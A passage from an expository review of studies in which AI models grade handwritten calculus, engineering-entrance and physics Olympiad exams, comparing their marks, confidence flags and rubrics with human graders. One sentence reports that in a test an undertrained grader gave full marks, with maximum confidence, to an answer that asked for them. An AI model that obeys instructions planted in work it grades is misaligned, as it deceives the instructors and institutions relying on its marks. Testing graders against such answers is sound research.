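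The same rule did less well on a calculus exam. In *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*, Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025) had GPT-5 grade the open-ended answers of 342 first-year students in biology, chemistry and health sciences, one page at a time and directly from the image. Without any filter, R² against the teaching assistants was 0.85. With a misfit limit of 0.3, the system accepted 81% of judgements and R² rose to 0.89. Reaching 0.95 required lowering the limit to 0.2 and sending a person everything GPT-5 marked as wrong, which left GPT-5 about 30% of the grading. The fitted line has a slope of 0.92 and an offset of 1.12, so GPT-5 tended to give higher scores than the assistants to students with fewer than about 14 points, and the average student had 7.35. One student made a sign error and then continued correctly from the wrong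 result. The assistant gave credit for the later step and GPT-5 did not, but the misfit rule flagged the judgement because the student was otherwise strong. The exam also gave item response theory little data, because most of the points came from multiple-choice questions and many students barely tried the open-ended ones.

#### The model's own flags

In 2026, GPT-6 Astra itself flagged parts for human review, for example when it could not read something, found two conflicting final answers or was unsure how to apply the rubric. If it flagged any criterion, Kortemeyer removed the whole part from the comparison. The model did not flag a zero if it was confident that the work was wrong or missing.

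To compare coverage with the older studies, Kortemeyer counted judgements using the 85 items of the 2025 rubric, for a total of 21,420 across 252 exams. The AI kept 13,453 of them, or 62.8%, and R² for the accepted work was 0.98. Coverage was lowest on the aircraft engine problem, at 45.7%, and between 64% and 72% on the other three. The 62.8% does not measure the time saved, because an assistant who checks one flagged step may have to read the whole page around it.

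The flags seem to have found some of the large disagreements, although the changing amount of work per student inflates this R² too. They did not single out the work that GPT-6 Astra graded more generously than the assistants. On the full exam, it was at most 1.85 points more generous on average, and on the 62.8% of the work it had not flagged, it was still at least 1.18 points more generous. That work therefore contained at least 64% of the extra points, about the share expected if it had flagged work at random. A department would have to correct for the generosity separately.

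The flags also can't be adjusted, because GPT-6 Astra chooses what to flag by criteria that Kortemeyer calls opaque. With a spread or a misfit, an exam office can tighten the limit and see how much more work goes to people.

| System | What decided whether a person checks | Share accepted | R², all work | R², accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Spread over ten runs | 84% | 0.46 | 0.49 |
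| 2025 | Misfit, credit only | 50% | 0.43 to 0.48 | 0.91 |
| 2026 | The model's own flags | 62.8% | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The shares are not strictly comparable because the systems accepted or rejected different units of work: whole exams in 2024, rubric items in 2025 and parts in 2026. The all-work column does not have this problem, and it shows the largest improvement. GPT-6 Astra agreed more closely with the assistants on all the work than the 2025 system did on the half it accepted.

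#### Which signal to trust

The ETH studies changed the signal and the model at the same time, so they cannot show which signal is best. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared three signals on the same models and answers: the model's stated confidence, its agreement with itself over five runs, and the probability it gave to the word "yes" or "no" in its verdict. Seven open models, from 4 to 120 billion parameters, decided whether typed science answers met a rubric item.

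Stated confidence was the best calibrated. It differed from the share of decisions that were right by 17 percentage points on average, compared with 23 for repeated runs and 24 for word probability. To be useful for choosing work to review, though, a signal mainly has to be lower for wrong decisions than for right ones. The usual measure is how often a randomly chosen right decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 50% expected by chance. For the four larger models, this was 61% to 64% for stated confidence, 62% to 66% for word probability and 54% to 56% for repeated runs. All three signals are weak. Repeated runs are nearly useless because all five runs agreed on about 90% of the decisions.

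If a school wanted no more than 10% errors among the grading decisions it accepted, it could have accepted at most 31% of the larger models' decisions on average on one of the three sets of answers, and far fewer on the others. With repeated runs, it could have accepted less than 1%. These models are much weaker than GPT-6 Astra, and the answers they graded were typed, so there was no illegible handwriting to flag. The results are still a reason to test a model's flags before relying on them.

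Someone also has to choose the limit. The ETH researchers tried many limits on the exams they studied and reported the agreement each one gave, which was possible only because the assistants had already graded everything. A department that used the same misfit limit on next year's exam could not count on the same R². *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes a safer procedure from earlier work by Funayama and colleagues, who used a separate batch of marked answers to set a limit that kept errors below a chosen rate. *CHiL(L)Grader* (2026) goes further, adjusting the model's confidence after training to match how often the model is right and continuing to train it on teachers' corrections so that it can gradually grade more of the answers.

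A limit that works in one course may fail in another. *CHiLLER* (2026), which describes a system that lets teachers move the limit themselves, found that the reliability of the system's confidence depended strongly on the course. The paper also tested answers containing instructions to the grader. A version of the grader without enough training for the task gave full marks, with maximum confidence, to an answer that included a request for them.

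## A Belgian engineering entrance exam in mathematics

UCLouvain, a French-speaking university in Belgium, requires applicants to its civil engineering courses to pass an entrance exam. The June 2026 exam consisted of four written tests over two days, in geometry, trigonometry, algebra and calculus. Teams of four to seven professors and teaching assistants marked the 1,752 scripts on Gradescope, an online marking platform. Schaus and Ronval, who work at the university, then had two lightweight AI models mark every script again. The models received one answer at a time, whereas GPT-6 Astra at ETH had received each student's whole exam at once.

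### One answer per request

The software cuts each scanned script into rectangles, each containing a printed question and the space for the student's answer. It sends the model one rectangle at a time, along with the rubric for that question and general instructions to accept any equivalent method, ignore crossed-out work, and forgive small copying slips mid-calculation. Each request starts afresh, so a student's other answers and the previous student's script cannot influence the mark. In the Cardiff study, ChatGPT's marks rose by several points when it graded all the essays in one chat.

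The model writes a justification for the examiner, then feedback for the student, and finally "true" or "false" for each rubric item. Ordinary code adds up the points for the items marked "true".

This works only if the points for the items add up to the full mark. The university's own rubrics did not always have that form, because some instructors mixed items that add points with items that deduct them. Many items were also just brief reminders for colleagues. Schaus and Ronval kept the points for each question but had a language model spell out the items, and they turned every deduction into a positive condition. "Minus 1 for a missing sign" would become "1 point for both signs". The final rubrics for the four tests had 94 items across 14 questions. They then tested the wording on at most five scripts per question, checking that weak, average and strong answers got low, middling and high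 marks.

Yes-or-no items had already worked well on a smaller set of engineering mathematics work. Chen, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Qualitative Rubrics and AI*, split the rubrics for 15 questions into 71 such items and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet grade 50 submissions. One original rubric described three levels of proof that a system is linear, worth 0–2, 3–4 and 5 marks. The researchers replaced it with five questions, such as whether the solution correctly proves additivity. The model's accuracy was 92.5%, comparable to that of two experienced graders, but it graded typed transcripts that people had checked, so it did not have to read handwriting.

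*ResearchRubrics* (2025) tested AI graders on reports written by other AI systems. The graders' agreement with people was about 20 percentage points higher when each item had two possible verdicts instead of three. Much of that gain is due to chance, since a random guess is more often right with two options than with three. Yes-or-no items also make partial credit coarser.

### The missing negative root

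In Schaus and Ronval's example, the student solving sin²(4x) + cos⁴(2x) = 1 forgets a negative square root. The student's formulas give four of the six solutions from 0° up to, but not including, 180°, and omit those near 62.6° and 117.4°.

The table shows how Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash marked this answer. The last column comes from UCLouvain's *Examen d’admission*, the university's solutions to its September 2026 trigonometry test, which contained the same equation.

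| Step | Points in the AI's rubric | Gemini's verdict | Points in the university's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the double-angle formula | 2 | True | 1 |
| Reach the factorised equation | 2 | True | 3 |
| Solve the case sin(2x) = 0 | 1.5 | True | 1 |
| Solve the case cos²(2x) = 1/3 | 2 | False | 1 for both signs, 1.5 for the rest |
| State the full set of solutions | 0.5 | True | 0.5 |
| **Student's total** | **6 out of 8** | | **5.5 or 7 out of 8** |

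The university's scheme deducts 1 point for the missing sign. A grader who accepted the rest of the case as consistent with that error would give 7, and one who insisted on a complete solution would give 5.5. Gemini could give neither score, because its rubric covers the sign and the steps after it in a single item. A student who left the second case blank would lose the same 2 points as this student.

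The university's solutions also show five valid methods. One rewrites the whole equation in terms of cos(4x):

$$3\cos^2(4x) - 2\cos(4x) - 1 = 0,$$

so cos(4x) is 1 or −1/3. A student who does this never uses the double-angle formula for sin(4x), which the first rubric item names, and never has to take the square root that the fourth item checks. If the model read the first item literally, it would take 2 points off a perfect solution. Only the general instruction to accept equivalent methods prevents this, and the trial on five scripts may not test it. If 5% of students use a particular method, five randomly chosen scripts will contain no example of it 77% of the time.

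Schaus and Ronval used AI-generated handwriting in the example to protect applicants' privacy, so it doesn't show how well Gemini reads real scripts. To test Gemini's feedback, they used 442 real answers to a trigonometry question. They gave Gemini each answer with five feedback paragraphs, one written for that answer and four for other students' answers. It picked the right paragraph for 89.6% of the scripts, compared with 20% expected by chance. The feedback is therefore specific to each student, but it may still be wrong. Gemini had written the paragraphs itself, so if it misread a page the same way twice, it would match the page with its own mistaken comment.

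### Gemini and the human graders

The table compares Gemini's marks with the graders'. A pass means at least half the maximum mark. The last row is calculated from the percentages above it.

| | Geometry | Trigonometry | Algebra | Calculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts | 435 | 442 | 438 | 437 |
| Maximum mark | 40 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Graders' average | 16.18 | 10.20 | 8.70 | 20.34 |
| Gemini's average | 15.09 | 9.53 | 8.62 | 20.87 |
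| Correlation (r) | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Mean absolute error | 1.89 | 1.42 | 1.19 | 2.78 |
| The same, as a share of the scale | 4.7% | 7.1% | 6.0% | 5.6% |
| Same pass or fail result | 92.0% | 85.3% | 88.6% | 89.0% |
| Students with a different result | 35 | 65 | 50 | 48 |

Gemini's scores show almost no compression. The slopes of the fitted lines are between 0.92 and 1.00, so for every ten extra marks the graders gave, Gemini gave nine or ten extra on average, compared with fewer than three on the British psychology essays.

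Some of the marking was probably easy. Most applicants failed three of the four tests, which suggests that many answers were blank or abandoned, and a blank answer is easy to mark as zero. In the September trigonometry test, 6 of the 20 points were for short questions on which students wrote only the final answer.

Schaus and Ronval compared only the totals with the graders' marks, so errors on separate items could cancel out, as they did for one student in the 2024 ETH study. They did check that Gemini used the whole rubric. It marked each of the 94 items "true" for between 3.4% and 92.7% of scripts, but this does not show that it gave the items to the right students.

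Gemini and the graders disagreed about whether the applicant had passed in about 198 of the 1,752 scripts, or 11%. Passing everyone in trigonometry and failing everyone in the other tests would have led to disagreement with the graders on 34% to 40% of scripts in each test. Disagreement was highest in trigonometry, partly because many applicants were just above the pass mark of 10. The median mark was 11 and 65% of applicants got at least 10, so at least 67 applicants scored between 10 and 11. Gemini's marks were 0.67 points lower than the graders' on average, enough to push some of these applicants below 10.

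According to Schaus and Ronval, nearly all the disagreements concerned scripts that the graders had placed within 1.5 points of the pass mark. This is hard to believe for calculus, which was marked out of 50. If the graders' marks follow a bell curve, only about 45 to 50 scripts were that close to the pass mark of 25, and Gemini would have had to reverse the result on nearly all of them to account for 48 disagreements. Some of the disagreements probably concerned scripts further from the pass mark.

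The effect on admissions depends on how a university combines the tests. The University of Liège, for example, guarantees a pass on its own entrance exam to candidates who score at least 10 out of 20 in every subject (ULiège, 2024). If UCLouvain required applicants to pass all four of its tests, and disagreements were independent across tests, Gemini and the graders would disagree on at least one test for about 38% of applicants. Fewer applicants would get a different overall result, because those who clearly failed one test would not be helped by passing another.

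### A compact open model

Schaus and Ronval also tested GLM 5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Its weights are open, so a university can run it on its own computers without sending scripts to an outside company. In geometry it came close to Gemini, with a correlation of 0.93 and the same pass or fail result as the graders on 89.7% of scripts.

In calculus, GLM's marks averaged 4.85 points out of 50 higher than the graders', and it disagreed with them about passing for 100 applicants, twice as many as Gemini did. On the fitted line, an applicant who got 21 points from the graders, a clear fail, would get nearly 26 from GLM and pass. GLM's justifications suggest it marked higher because, in long derivations with a subtle error in the algebra or a limit, it tended to accept an intermediate step if the formula resembled the expected one. Gemini more often checked that one line followed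 from the line before.

Taking 4.85 points off every mark GLM gave would lower its root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight, from 7.6 points to 5.9, still above Gemini's uncorrected 3.8. In trigonometry GLM's correlation with the graders was only 0.77. Schaus and Ronval attribute this to the many equivalent forms of a trigonometric expression, which are hard to tell from sign errors in dense handwriting. They tested only one open model, and a larger one might do better.

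### The same scripts graded four times

Gemini also graded the 435 geometry scripts four times. Marks from two runs differed by 0.58 points out of 40 on average, compared with about 1.9 between Gemini's marks and the graders'. The intraclass correlation for a single run was 0.99. Nearly half the applicants, 213, got the same total every time, but for 30 others the highest and lowest totals were more than 3 points apart.

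The separate verdicts were steadier than the totals, with all four runs agreeing on 97.07% of them. A geometry total depends on 28 verdicts, however. If each had an independent 2.93% chance of varying, all 28 would stay the same for

$$0.9707^{28} \approx 0.43$$

of the scripts, close to the 49% of applicants whose totals never changed. The two least stable items, with full agreement on 88% and 92% of scripts, belonged to a written geometric proof, in which the model had to decide whether an argument was sufficient.

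For 23 applicants, or 5.3%, some runs gave a pass and others a fail. Their average mark of 19.88 doesn't confirm, as Schaus and Ronval say it does, that results flip only right at the pass mark of 20. A split result requires a mark below 20 on one run and at least 20 on another, so the average would be near 20 in any case. An applicant with 17 on two runs and 23 on the other two would average exactly 20.

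Repeating the grading hardly made it more accurate. The average of the four runs was off by 1.87 points, compared with 1.88 to 2.01 for the single runs. As with the short answers, averaging reduced only the random part of the error. The gap between two runs had a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so the random variance of a single mark is 1.14²/2, or about 0.65. The average squared gap between Gemini and the graders was 2.49², or about 6.2. Variation between runs therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the squared error.

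These results are for one model, and others can be much less consistent. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded 23 students' programming notebooks five times each and gave 15 of them the same score every time. GPT-5 did so for only 3, and its scores for a single student differed by as much as 5 points. The researchers link the difference to temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of the model's word choice. They could set it to zero for GPT-4.1 but not for GPT-5.

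A model's scores can also be stable from run to run and then change when its provider updates it. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, an upgrade within one model family shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. Regularly re-scoring the same 20 essays caught four of the five shifts in that study. A department could do the same with a set of old exam scripts.

AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a Saudi computer graphics exam with handwritten answers in Arabic and English. The model graded 15 scripts twice, a week apart, and the two sets of marks had an intraclass correlation of 0.96. On 20 other scripts, its marks had a correlation of 0.97 with the lecturer's but were 0.68 points out of 20 higher on average. It was weakest on drawings. AlGhamdi, who taught the course, was the only human grader.

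### Clerical errors in the human marks

Schaus and Ronval examined the few scripts on which Gemini and the graders differed most, and several times found that Gemini was right. Graders working through hundreds of scripts on Gradescope had occasionally clicked "fully correct" instead of the neighbouring "not answered", giving full marks to a blank answer. Applicants can review their marked scripts, and those who had lost points through such errors generally got them back, while those who had gained points did not report it. The clerical errors left in the data therefore mostly favour applicants, which makes Gemini look too strict.

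If such errors had given 10 undeserved points to a blank answer in five of the 435 geometry scripts, they would have raised the graders' average by 0.11 points, a tenth of the gap of about 1.1 between the graders and Gemini. But they would account for 5 × 10²/435, or 1.15, of the average squared error of 6.2, which is nearly a fifth. A few wrong clicks could therefore explain a good part of the largest disagreements, but hardly any of Gemini's average strictness in geometry.

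Schaus and Ronval conclude that human error accounts for a non-negligible share of the remaining gap, but they do not count the errors. An audit of the largest disagreements would also miss any mistake that Gemini and the grader shared. Having new graders mark a random sample of scripts, without seeing either mark, would give a better estimate. It would also show whether a gap of 1.9 points in geometry is large compared with the usual gap between two of the university's own graders, which nobody has measured on this exam.

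Even so, the audit suggests that an AI grader can be useful without setting the marks, by finding marking errors in students' favour, which students have no reason to report. Chen and colleagues' two graders in Melbourne also valued Claude as a second reviewer because it caught small mistakes, but they did not consider it reliable enough to grade alone, especially on unconventional solutions.

### Work outside the box

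The cropping can lose work that UCLouvain tells students to write elsewhere. In the September calculus test (UCLouvain, *Examen d'admission*, 2026), students who needed more room had to continue in a box on the last page and say so at the bottom of the original box. Schaus and Ronval suggest sending a script to a person if the model detects a pointer to another page or gives an unexpected zero. A zero would reveal an answer written entirely elsewhere. But if a student solved half the problem in the original box and the model missed the note, the half mark would look plausible and nobody would check it.

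Schaus also wrote Gradaly, the software that ran the experiments, and so has an interest in good results. A test by another university, with its own rubrics, would be stronger evidence. The exams, answers and instructions were in French. Every question was mathematical, so most rubric items had a definite answer. Gemini's verdicts varied most on the written geometric proof, which suggests they would be less stable in subjects where students mainly argue a case.

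## Physics Olympiad selection in India

Unlike the Belgian applicants, who each had to reach a fixed mark, candidates for India's physics Olympiad team compete for a fixed number of places, so a student's result also depends on everyone else's marks. Pathak and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.5, an older model than GPT-6 Astra, grade handwritten scripts from two stages of this competition and from a university exam. They checked whether the AI's marks would have led to the same decisions.

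The competition's first round usually draws 40,000 to 50,000 students. About 350 go on to a national theory paper, 35 to 40 of those go to a selection camp, and five from the camp form the team for the International Physics Olympiad. The study covers 520 scripts, or 10,364 scanned pages.

| Assessment | Students | Scripts | Pages | What the marks decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National theory paper | 350 | 350 | 5,600 | Places at the camp |
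| Selection camp (two theory and three experimental exams) | 26 | 130 | 4,164 | The team of five |
| University exam in quantum mechanics | 40 | 40 | 600 | Course grades |

Theory counts for 60% of the camp ranking and experiments for 40%, as in the international competition. The national paper and the camp exams come from different years, so the study cannot follow one group of candidates through both stages.

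### The official marks

One examiner marked each question and a second checked the mark. The examiners settled any concerns from the check before releasing the results. Candidates for the national paper could then ask for regrading, and students at the camp and the university could look through their scripts and discuss the marks with the examiners.

The Homi Bhabha Centre for Science Education (HBCSE) in Mumbai organises the programme, and its web page *science olympiad 2025 2026* (2026) gives the rules for the 2026 national papers. Any correct alternative method earns full credit. Where a question needs reasoning or calculation, students get full credit only if they justify their answer in writing with the necessary steps. The centre publishes provisional solutions and takes comments on them for several days before finalising them.

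These checks make the official marks a better reference score than those in most of the other studies. But they do not measure how much two examiners would differ, because the second examiner checked an existing mark instead of marking independently. As at UCLouvain, appeals mostly correct errors that made marks too low, so the remaining errors probably favour students slightly.

### Two rounds of grading

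The AI received the questions, the solutions, the official rubrics and the scans, from which the researchers had erased all human marks and comments. The rubrics already covered partial credit, common errors, alternative solutions and the treatment of later steps that follow correctly from an earlier mistake.

After the first round, the researchers compared the AI's marks with the official ones and studied the largest disagreements. They rewrote the rubric for three question parts, one from each assessment, and changed the general instructions. In the second round, the AI graded everything again without access to its earlier marks or the official ones. It had to work through each script page by page, note where it found the evidence for each mark, keep to the permitted scoring steps, and say how confident it was.

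### Totals, places and the team

The AI's total scores correlated with the official totals at 0.91 to 0.97 in round one and 0.93 to 0.96 in round two. Although the correlations changed little, the mean absolute error fell from 7.1% of the maximum mark to 4.8% on the national paper, and from 9.4% to 3.8% on the quantum mechanics exam. In round one, the AI's marks were on average higher than the official ones in every assessment. Round two removed much of this upward shift, which correlation does not measure.

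The next table shows how many students appear in both the AI's ranking and the official ranking. The last column shows the average number that would appear in both if the AI had ranked the students at random.

| Group | Round one | Round two | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| National paper, top 50 of 350 | 40 | 40 | 7 |
| National paper, top 40 | 31 | 31 | 5 |
| National paper, top 10 | 3 | 7 | 0.3 |
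| Camp, top 20 of 26 | 19 | 19 | 15 |
| Camp, top 10 | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Camp, team of five | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The top 40 on the national paper matters most to the students, because the camp takes 35 to 40 of them. If the camp had selected the top 40 by the AI's marks, nine students with an official place would have been left out. The revised instructions did not reduce that number.

A human marker with the same correlation would have done no better. If both sets of marks follow a bell curve, correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 imply that the two top-40 groups share about 30 to 32 students. At a correlation of 0.95, the two top-10 groups would share about seven, so the seven shared students in round two were about as expected and the three in round one were unusually few. A few marks can move several students in or out of so small a group, so some of the rise from three to seven may be due to chance.

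At the camp, the AI picked the same five students as the examiners in both rounds, although it ranked them in a different order. A random choice of five from 26 candidates would have a 1 in 65,780 chance of matching the official team. The camp ranking is based on five exams per candidate, so errors on single exams partly cancel. Even a fairly inaccurate grader would pick the right team if the gap between the fifth and sixth candidates were wide, but Pathak and colleagues do not report that gap.

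The researchers repeated the camp grading with GPT-5.5 Pro, a more intensive version of the model, and again got the same team. They also ran Pro at a higher setting on six camp scripts with large disagreements. This modestly reduced some of the disagreements, but the AI still tended to give too many marks.

On the quantum mechanics exam, the AI's marks led to the official course grade for 26 of the 40 students in round one and for 34 in round two, after the revision. The other six grades in round two were one step away from the official grade on a nine-step scale.

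### Agreement on single question parts

The examiners divided most questions into parts, each with its own maximum mark, and usually scored them in steps of half a mark. This gives 7,058 comparisons between the AI's score and the official score.

| | Parts | Same score, round one | Same score, round two | More than one mark apart, round one | More than one mark apart, round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
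| National paper | 4,200 | 61% | 71% | 15% | 8% |
| Camp, theory | 1,482 | 70% | 75% | 8% | 6% |
| Camp, experiments | 416 | 45% | 56% | 25% | 14% |
| Quantum mechanics | 960 | 63% | 69% | 8% | 4% |
| **All** | **7,058** | **63%** | **70%** | **13%** | **7%** |

Each script on the national paper has 12 of these parts. In round two, the scores for 8% of parts were more than one mark apart, so the average candidate had about one such disagreement, even though the totals correlated well.

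The AI was much better at recognising fully correct or fully wrong work than at scoring partly correct work. In round two, it gave zero to 80% of the parts that the examiners had given zero, and full marks to 87% of the parts that they had given full marks. Where the examiners had given partial credit, the AI also gave partial credit 86% of the time, but it gave the same amount only 32.8% of the time, up from 24.6% in round one. When both gave partial credit, their scores differed by 0.72 marks on average.

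Given these percentages, partial-credit parts must make up between about a fifth and a third of all parts for the overall match rate to be 70%. They would then account for roughly half to 70% of the mismatches. They also tend to be worth more marks than other parts, since together they carry 40% of the available marks.

Some of this disagreement is unavoidable when examiners mark in half-mark steps. A part worth four marks has seven possible partial scores, from 0.5 to 3.5, and two careful examiners would often choose scores half a mark apart. The instructors at Notre Dame also agreed poorly on middling answers until they had a checklist. Kortemeyer cites research in which physics instructors differed in how much reasoning they required and how readily they gave students the benefit of the doubt.

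### Question types and recurring causes

The researchers assigned each part to one of five types. The table gives the mean difference and the mean absolute error as percentages of the part's maximum mark.

| Type | Parts | Mean difference, round one | Mean difference, round two | Mean absolute error, round one | Mean absolute error, round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written conceptual reasoning | 706 | +13.3 | +4.3 | 16.6 | 10.7 |
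| Diagrams and sketches | 1,082 | +3.8 | +2.5 | 10.6 | 7.7 |
| Numerical answers | 1,978 | +4.7 | +0.7 | 11.1 | 7.6 |
| Derivations | 2,876 | +4.8 | +2.3 | 11.4 | 9.1 |
| Experimental data and graphs | 416 | +3.3 | +4.4 | 9.3 | 6.6 |

The AI over-marked every type in both rounds. Weighting the rows by the number of parts gives a mean difference of +5.4% in round one and +2.2% in round two, with mean absolute errors of 11.6% and 8.5%. Splitting the error by direction, as for the Irvine quizzes, shows that over-marking fell from 8.5% to 5.3%, while under-marking stayed at 3.1%. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from withholding marks that the examiners had not given, whereas rerunning the same grader would have moved marks in both directions.

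Experimental work has the lowest average error in this table, but the camp's experiments had the lowest rate of identical scores in the previous table. Both can be true because the examiners combined several judgements into one large mark, so a gap of more than one mark could be a small share of the maximum. When the researchers compared the separate judgements, such as the quality of a table or the slope of a fitted line, 77% matched exactly. Smaller units are easier to match, so the 77% figure does not show that the AI judged experiments better than theory.

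The AI's most common fault was giving credit too easily. It gave marks to work the examiners had scored zero if that work contained plausible symbols, text, tables or parts of a diagram. In round two it still did this on about a fifth of the parts with an official zero, giving about one mark on average when it did. The AI also gave too much credit for correct-looking final answers reached through seriously faulty reasoning, which the centre's rule about written justification excludes.

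GPT-4.1 mini showed the same weakness at Irvine, and AlGhamdi reports that Claude sometimes gave marks on the Saudi exam for the right keywords, even when the answer showed little understanding. He also describes a study by Morjaria and colleagues (2024) in which ChatGPT-4 marked 60 short answers by medical students. Its marks were 0.37 to 0.47 points higher than the human markers' on a five-point scale, but the gap disappeared once the researchers gave it a rubric written for the question.

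Disagreements also arose when the AI recognised an earlier error but handled its consequences differently from the examiner, or read a diagram but missed a required feature, such as the curvature or a label. In experimental work, the AI usually found the tables, graphs and fitted lines, but it disagreed with the examiners more often when the mark depended on whether the data, fit, uncertainty and conclusion supported each other. In a few cases it also awarded fractions of a mark smaller than the scheme allowed, which a clear instruction or ordinary code can prevent.

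The AI also handled some difficult scripts well. One candidate derived the correct energy of a charged conductor,

$$\frac{Q_0^2}{8\pi\varepsilon_0}\left(\frac{1}{R_0}-\frac{1}{R}\right),$$

then lost a factor of two when copying the result into the summary box. The AI found the correct derivation in the working and gave full marks, as the examiners had. Another candidate drew the required graphs on later pages, outside the answer box, and the AI found them too. A system that crops each answer to its box, like the Belgian one, would not have had those pages.

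### The Grover diagram

One of the rewritten rubrics was for a three-mark question on Grover's algorithm, a method for searching an unsorted list with a quantum computer. Students had to draw and explain the algorithm as a rotation.

The state of the computer can be drawn as an arrow in a plane. One axis, written |x₀⟩, stands for the item being searched for, and the other, |x₀^⊥⟩, stands for all the other items combined. If the arrow makes an angle α with the second axis, the state is

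$$\cos\alpha\,|x_0^\perp\rangle + \sin\alpha\,|x_0\rangle.$$

The search starts at a small angle θ. Each step applies two operations. The oracle, O, reverses the sign of the |x₀⟩ part, which reflects the arrow in the |x₀^⊥⟩ axis. The diffusion operator, D, then reflects it in the line of the starting state. The angle changes as follows:

$$\alpha \;\xrightarrow{\;O\;}\; -\alpha \;\xrightarrow{\;D\;}\; 2\theta + \alpha.$$

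The combined step G = DO turns the arrow by 2θ towards the item. For a list of four items, θ is 30°, so one step brings the arrow to 90° and the search is certain to succeed.

The table compares the rubrics.

| Original rubric | Marks | Rewritten rubric | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagram with all symbols explained | 1 | Axes labelled as the two states | 0.5 |
| Detailed mathematical description of the Grover operator | 2 | Rotation by 2θ under G | 0.5 |
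| Incomplete answers: grader decides the split | – | Definition of \|x₀^⊥⟩ | 0.5 |
| | | Action of O | 0.5 |
| | | Action of G = DO | 1 |

One student drew a circuit diagram instead of the rotation and described the oracle and the diffusion step in words. The examiners gave this answer 0.5 marks, but in round one the AI gave it 2, treating the circuit as a supporting diagram and deducting a mark for the incomplete geometry. With the rewritten rubric, the AI did not accept the circuit as the required diagram and gave 0.5.

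The AI's total now matched the examiners', but the rewritten rubric has no item for a description in words. The AI commented that the answer lacked the mathematical action of both O and G, so applying the rubric literally would have given zero. Apparently the AI still used some discretion, here in the same way as the examiners.

Across all 40 students, the mean absolute error on this question fell from 1.1 marks to 0.4, and the correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.82. The AI matched the official score for 18 students, up from 6, and came within half a mark for 32, up from 14. This is a large gain, but more than half the students still got a different score, even though the question has only seven possible scores.

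### Rewriting the rubric on the same scripts

The researchers also rewrote the rubric for a camp question that asked for a thermodynamic cycle on a temperature–entropy diagram, the same kind of sketch as in the ETH exam. The original scheme gave half a mark for the "correct shape". The AI often gave this half mark to sketches with the right labels and arrows but the wrong curves, even though the model solution it had been given included the correct diagram. The new wording specified two vertical lines, two curves that steepen to the right, and the order of the four temperatures. The curves steepen because the slope for a gas heated at constant pressure is its temperature divided by its heat capacity, which grows as the gas gets hotter. With the new wording, the AI stopped giving the half mark in the cases the researchers had identified.

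An examiner who knows the subject fills in such conditions without thinking, but a model may not, even if the solution it is grading satisfies them. Writing the conditions down takes expert time before grading starts, but it could also help human graders agree.

The third rewritten rubric was for an eight-mark question on the national paper, in which candidates had to judge several statements about thermodynamics and give reasons. On 72 scripts, the mean absolute error fell from 38% of the maximum to 17%, or from about 3 marks to 1.4. This overstates the benefit, because the researchers regraded only scripts whose first-round grades were far from the official marks. If some of those gaps were partly due to chance, a second grading would have come closer even with the old rubric. The Grover result does not have this problem, since the researchers regraded every student's answer.

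The comparison between the rounds also has the same weakness as the Amsterdam test of the division-by-zero item. The researchers studied disagreements with the official marks, revised the instructions, and then used the same scripts for round two, so the new wording may suit these students' answers better than the next cohort's. Pathak and colleagues acknowledge this and say the gains should be confirmed on an untouched exam or reserved scripts. For the quantum mechanics exam, they could have revised the rubric using ten scripts and reported results for the other 30.

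The three rewritten parts carry only about 3.6% of the marks, so most of the improvement in round two must come from something else. General instructions, such as grading page by page, are less likely to depend on particular scripts and so more likely to work on a new exam. But the researchers introduced them all at once and did not repeat the first round unchanged, so their separate effects are unknown.

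Other studies avoided the problem in different ways. Schaus and Ronval finalized their wording using a handful of scripts per question, so nearly all the Belgian results are for scripts that played no part in it. In the 2025 ETH study, the researchers revised their rubrics without using the assistants' marks, and the revisions did not improve agreement on the totals. This could mean that disagreements with human marks are needed to reveal a vague rubric, or that the gain in India partly reflects fitting to the scripts. The comparison does not settle the matter, because the ETH system also worked from faulty transcripts.

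### Confident and wrong

In round two, the AI gave each part a confidence label and could ask for human review. Its marks were much closer to the official ones on the parts it graded with high confidence. The errors below are again percentages of the maximum mark.

| | High confidence | Medium or low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| National paper | 6.0% | 17.0% |
| Camp, theory | 5.3% | 27.1% |
| Camp, experiments | 6.9% | 25.6% |
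| Quantum mechanics | 9.8% | 28.2% |

For the camp, the researchers also calculated what would happen if examiners accepted the AI's score for every part that had high confidence and no request for review. Examiners would have accepted the scores for 1,724 of the 1,898 parts (91%), and 87 of those scores differed from the official score by more than one mark.

An error rate of 5% still leaves more than three large disagreements per candidate. The flags also missed most of the large disagreements. Based on the percentages for single question parts, about 147 of the camp's parts were more than one mark away from the official score in round two. If 87 of these were among the accepted parts, the flags caught only about 60, or four in ten. The flags were still useful for directing examiners, since about a third of the flagged parts had a large disagreement, compared with one in twenty of the rest.

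Part of the problem is that the AI rarely reported low confidence. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues found the same in other models, whose stated confidence was mostly high. A department that wanted to catch more errors would need a finer scale than three labels, or another signal such as misfit or a comparison with a human mark. Pathak and colleagues conclude that examiners can use the flags to decide what to look at first, but should still check the marks before accepting them.

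That limits how much work the AI can save. About 20 examiners spend two and a half days marking the national paper, often working more than 12 hours a day. The camp occupies about 25 people for four days. The study has no comparable record of the AI's running time or the examiners' hours, and grading page by page made the AI slower.

The researchers suggest, but have not tested, using the AI as a second reader that flags scripts for examiners to recheck. The official results stayed the same, and no examiner independently re-marked the disputed parts, so the study cannot show how often a recheck would have changed the mark.

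## AI grading in state tests and schools, and the rules on it

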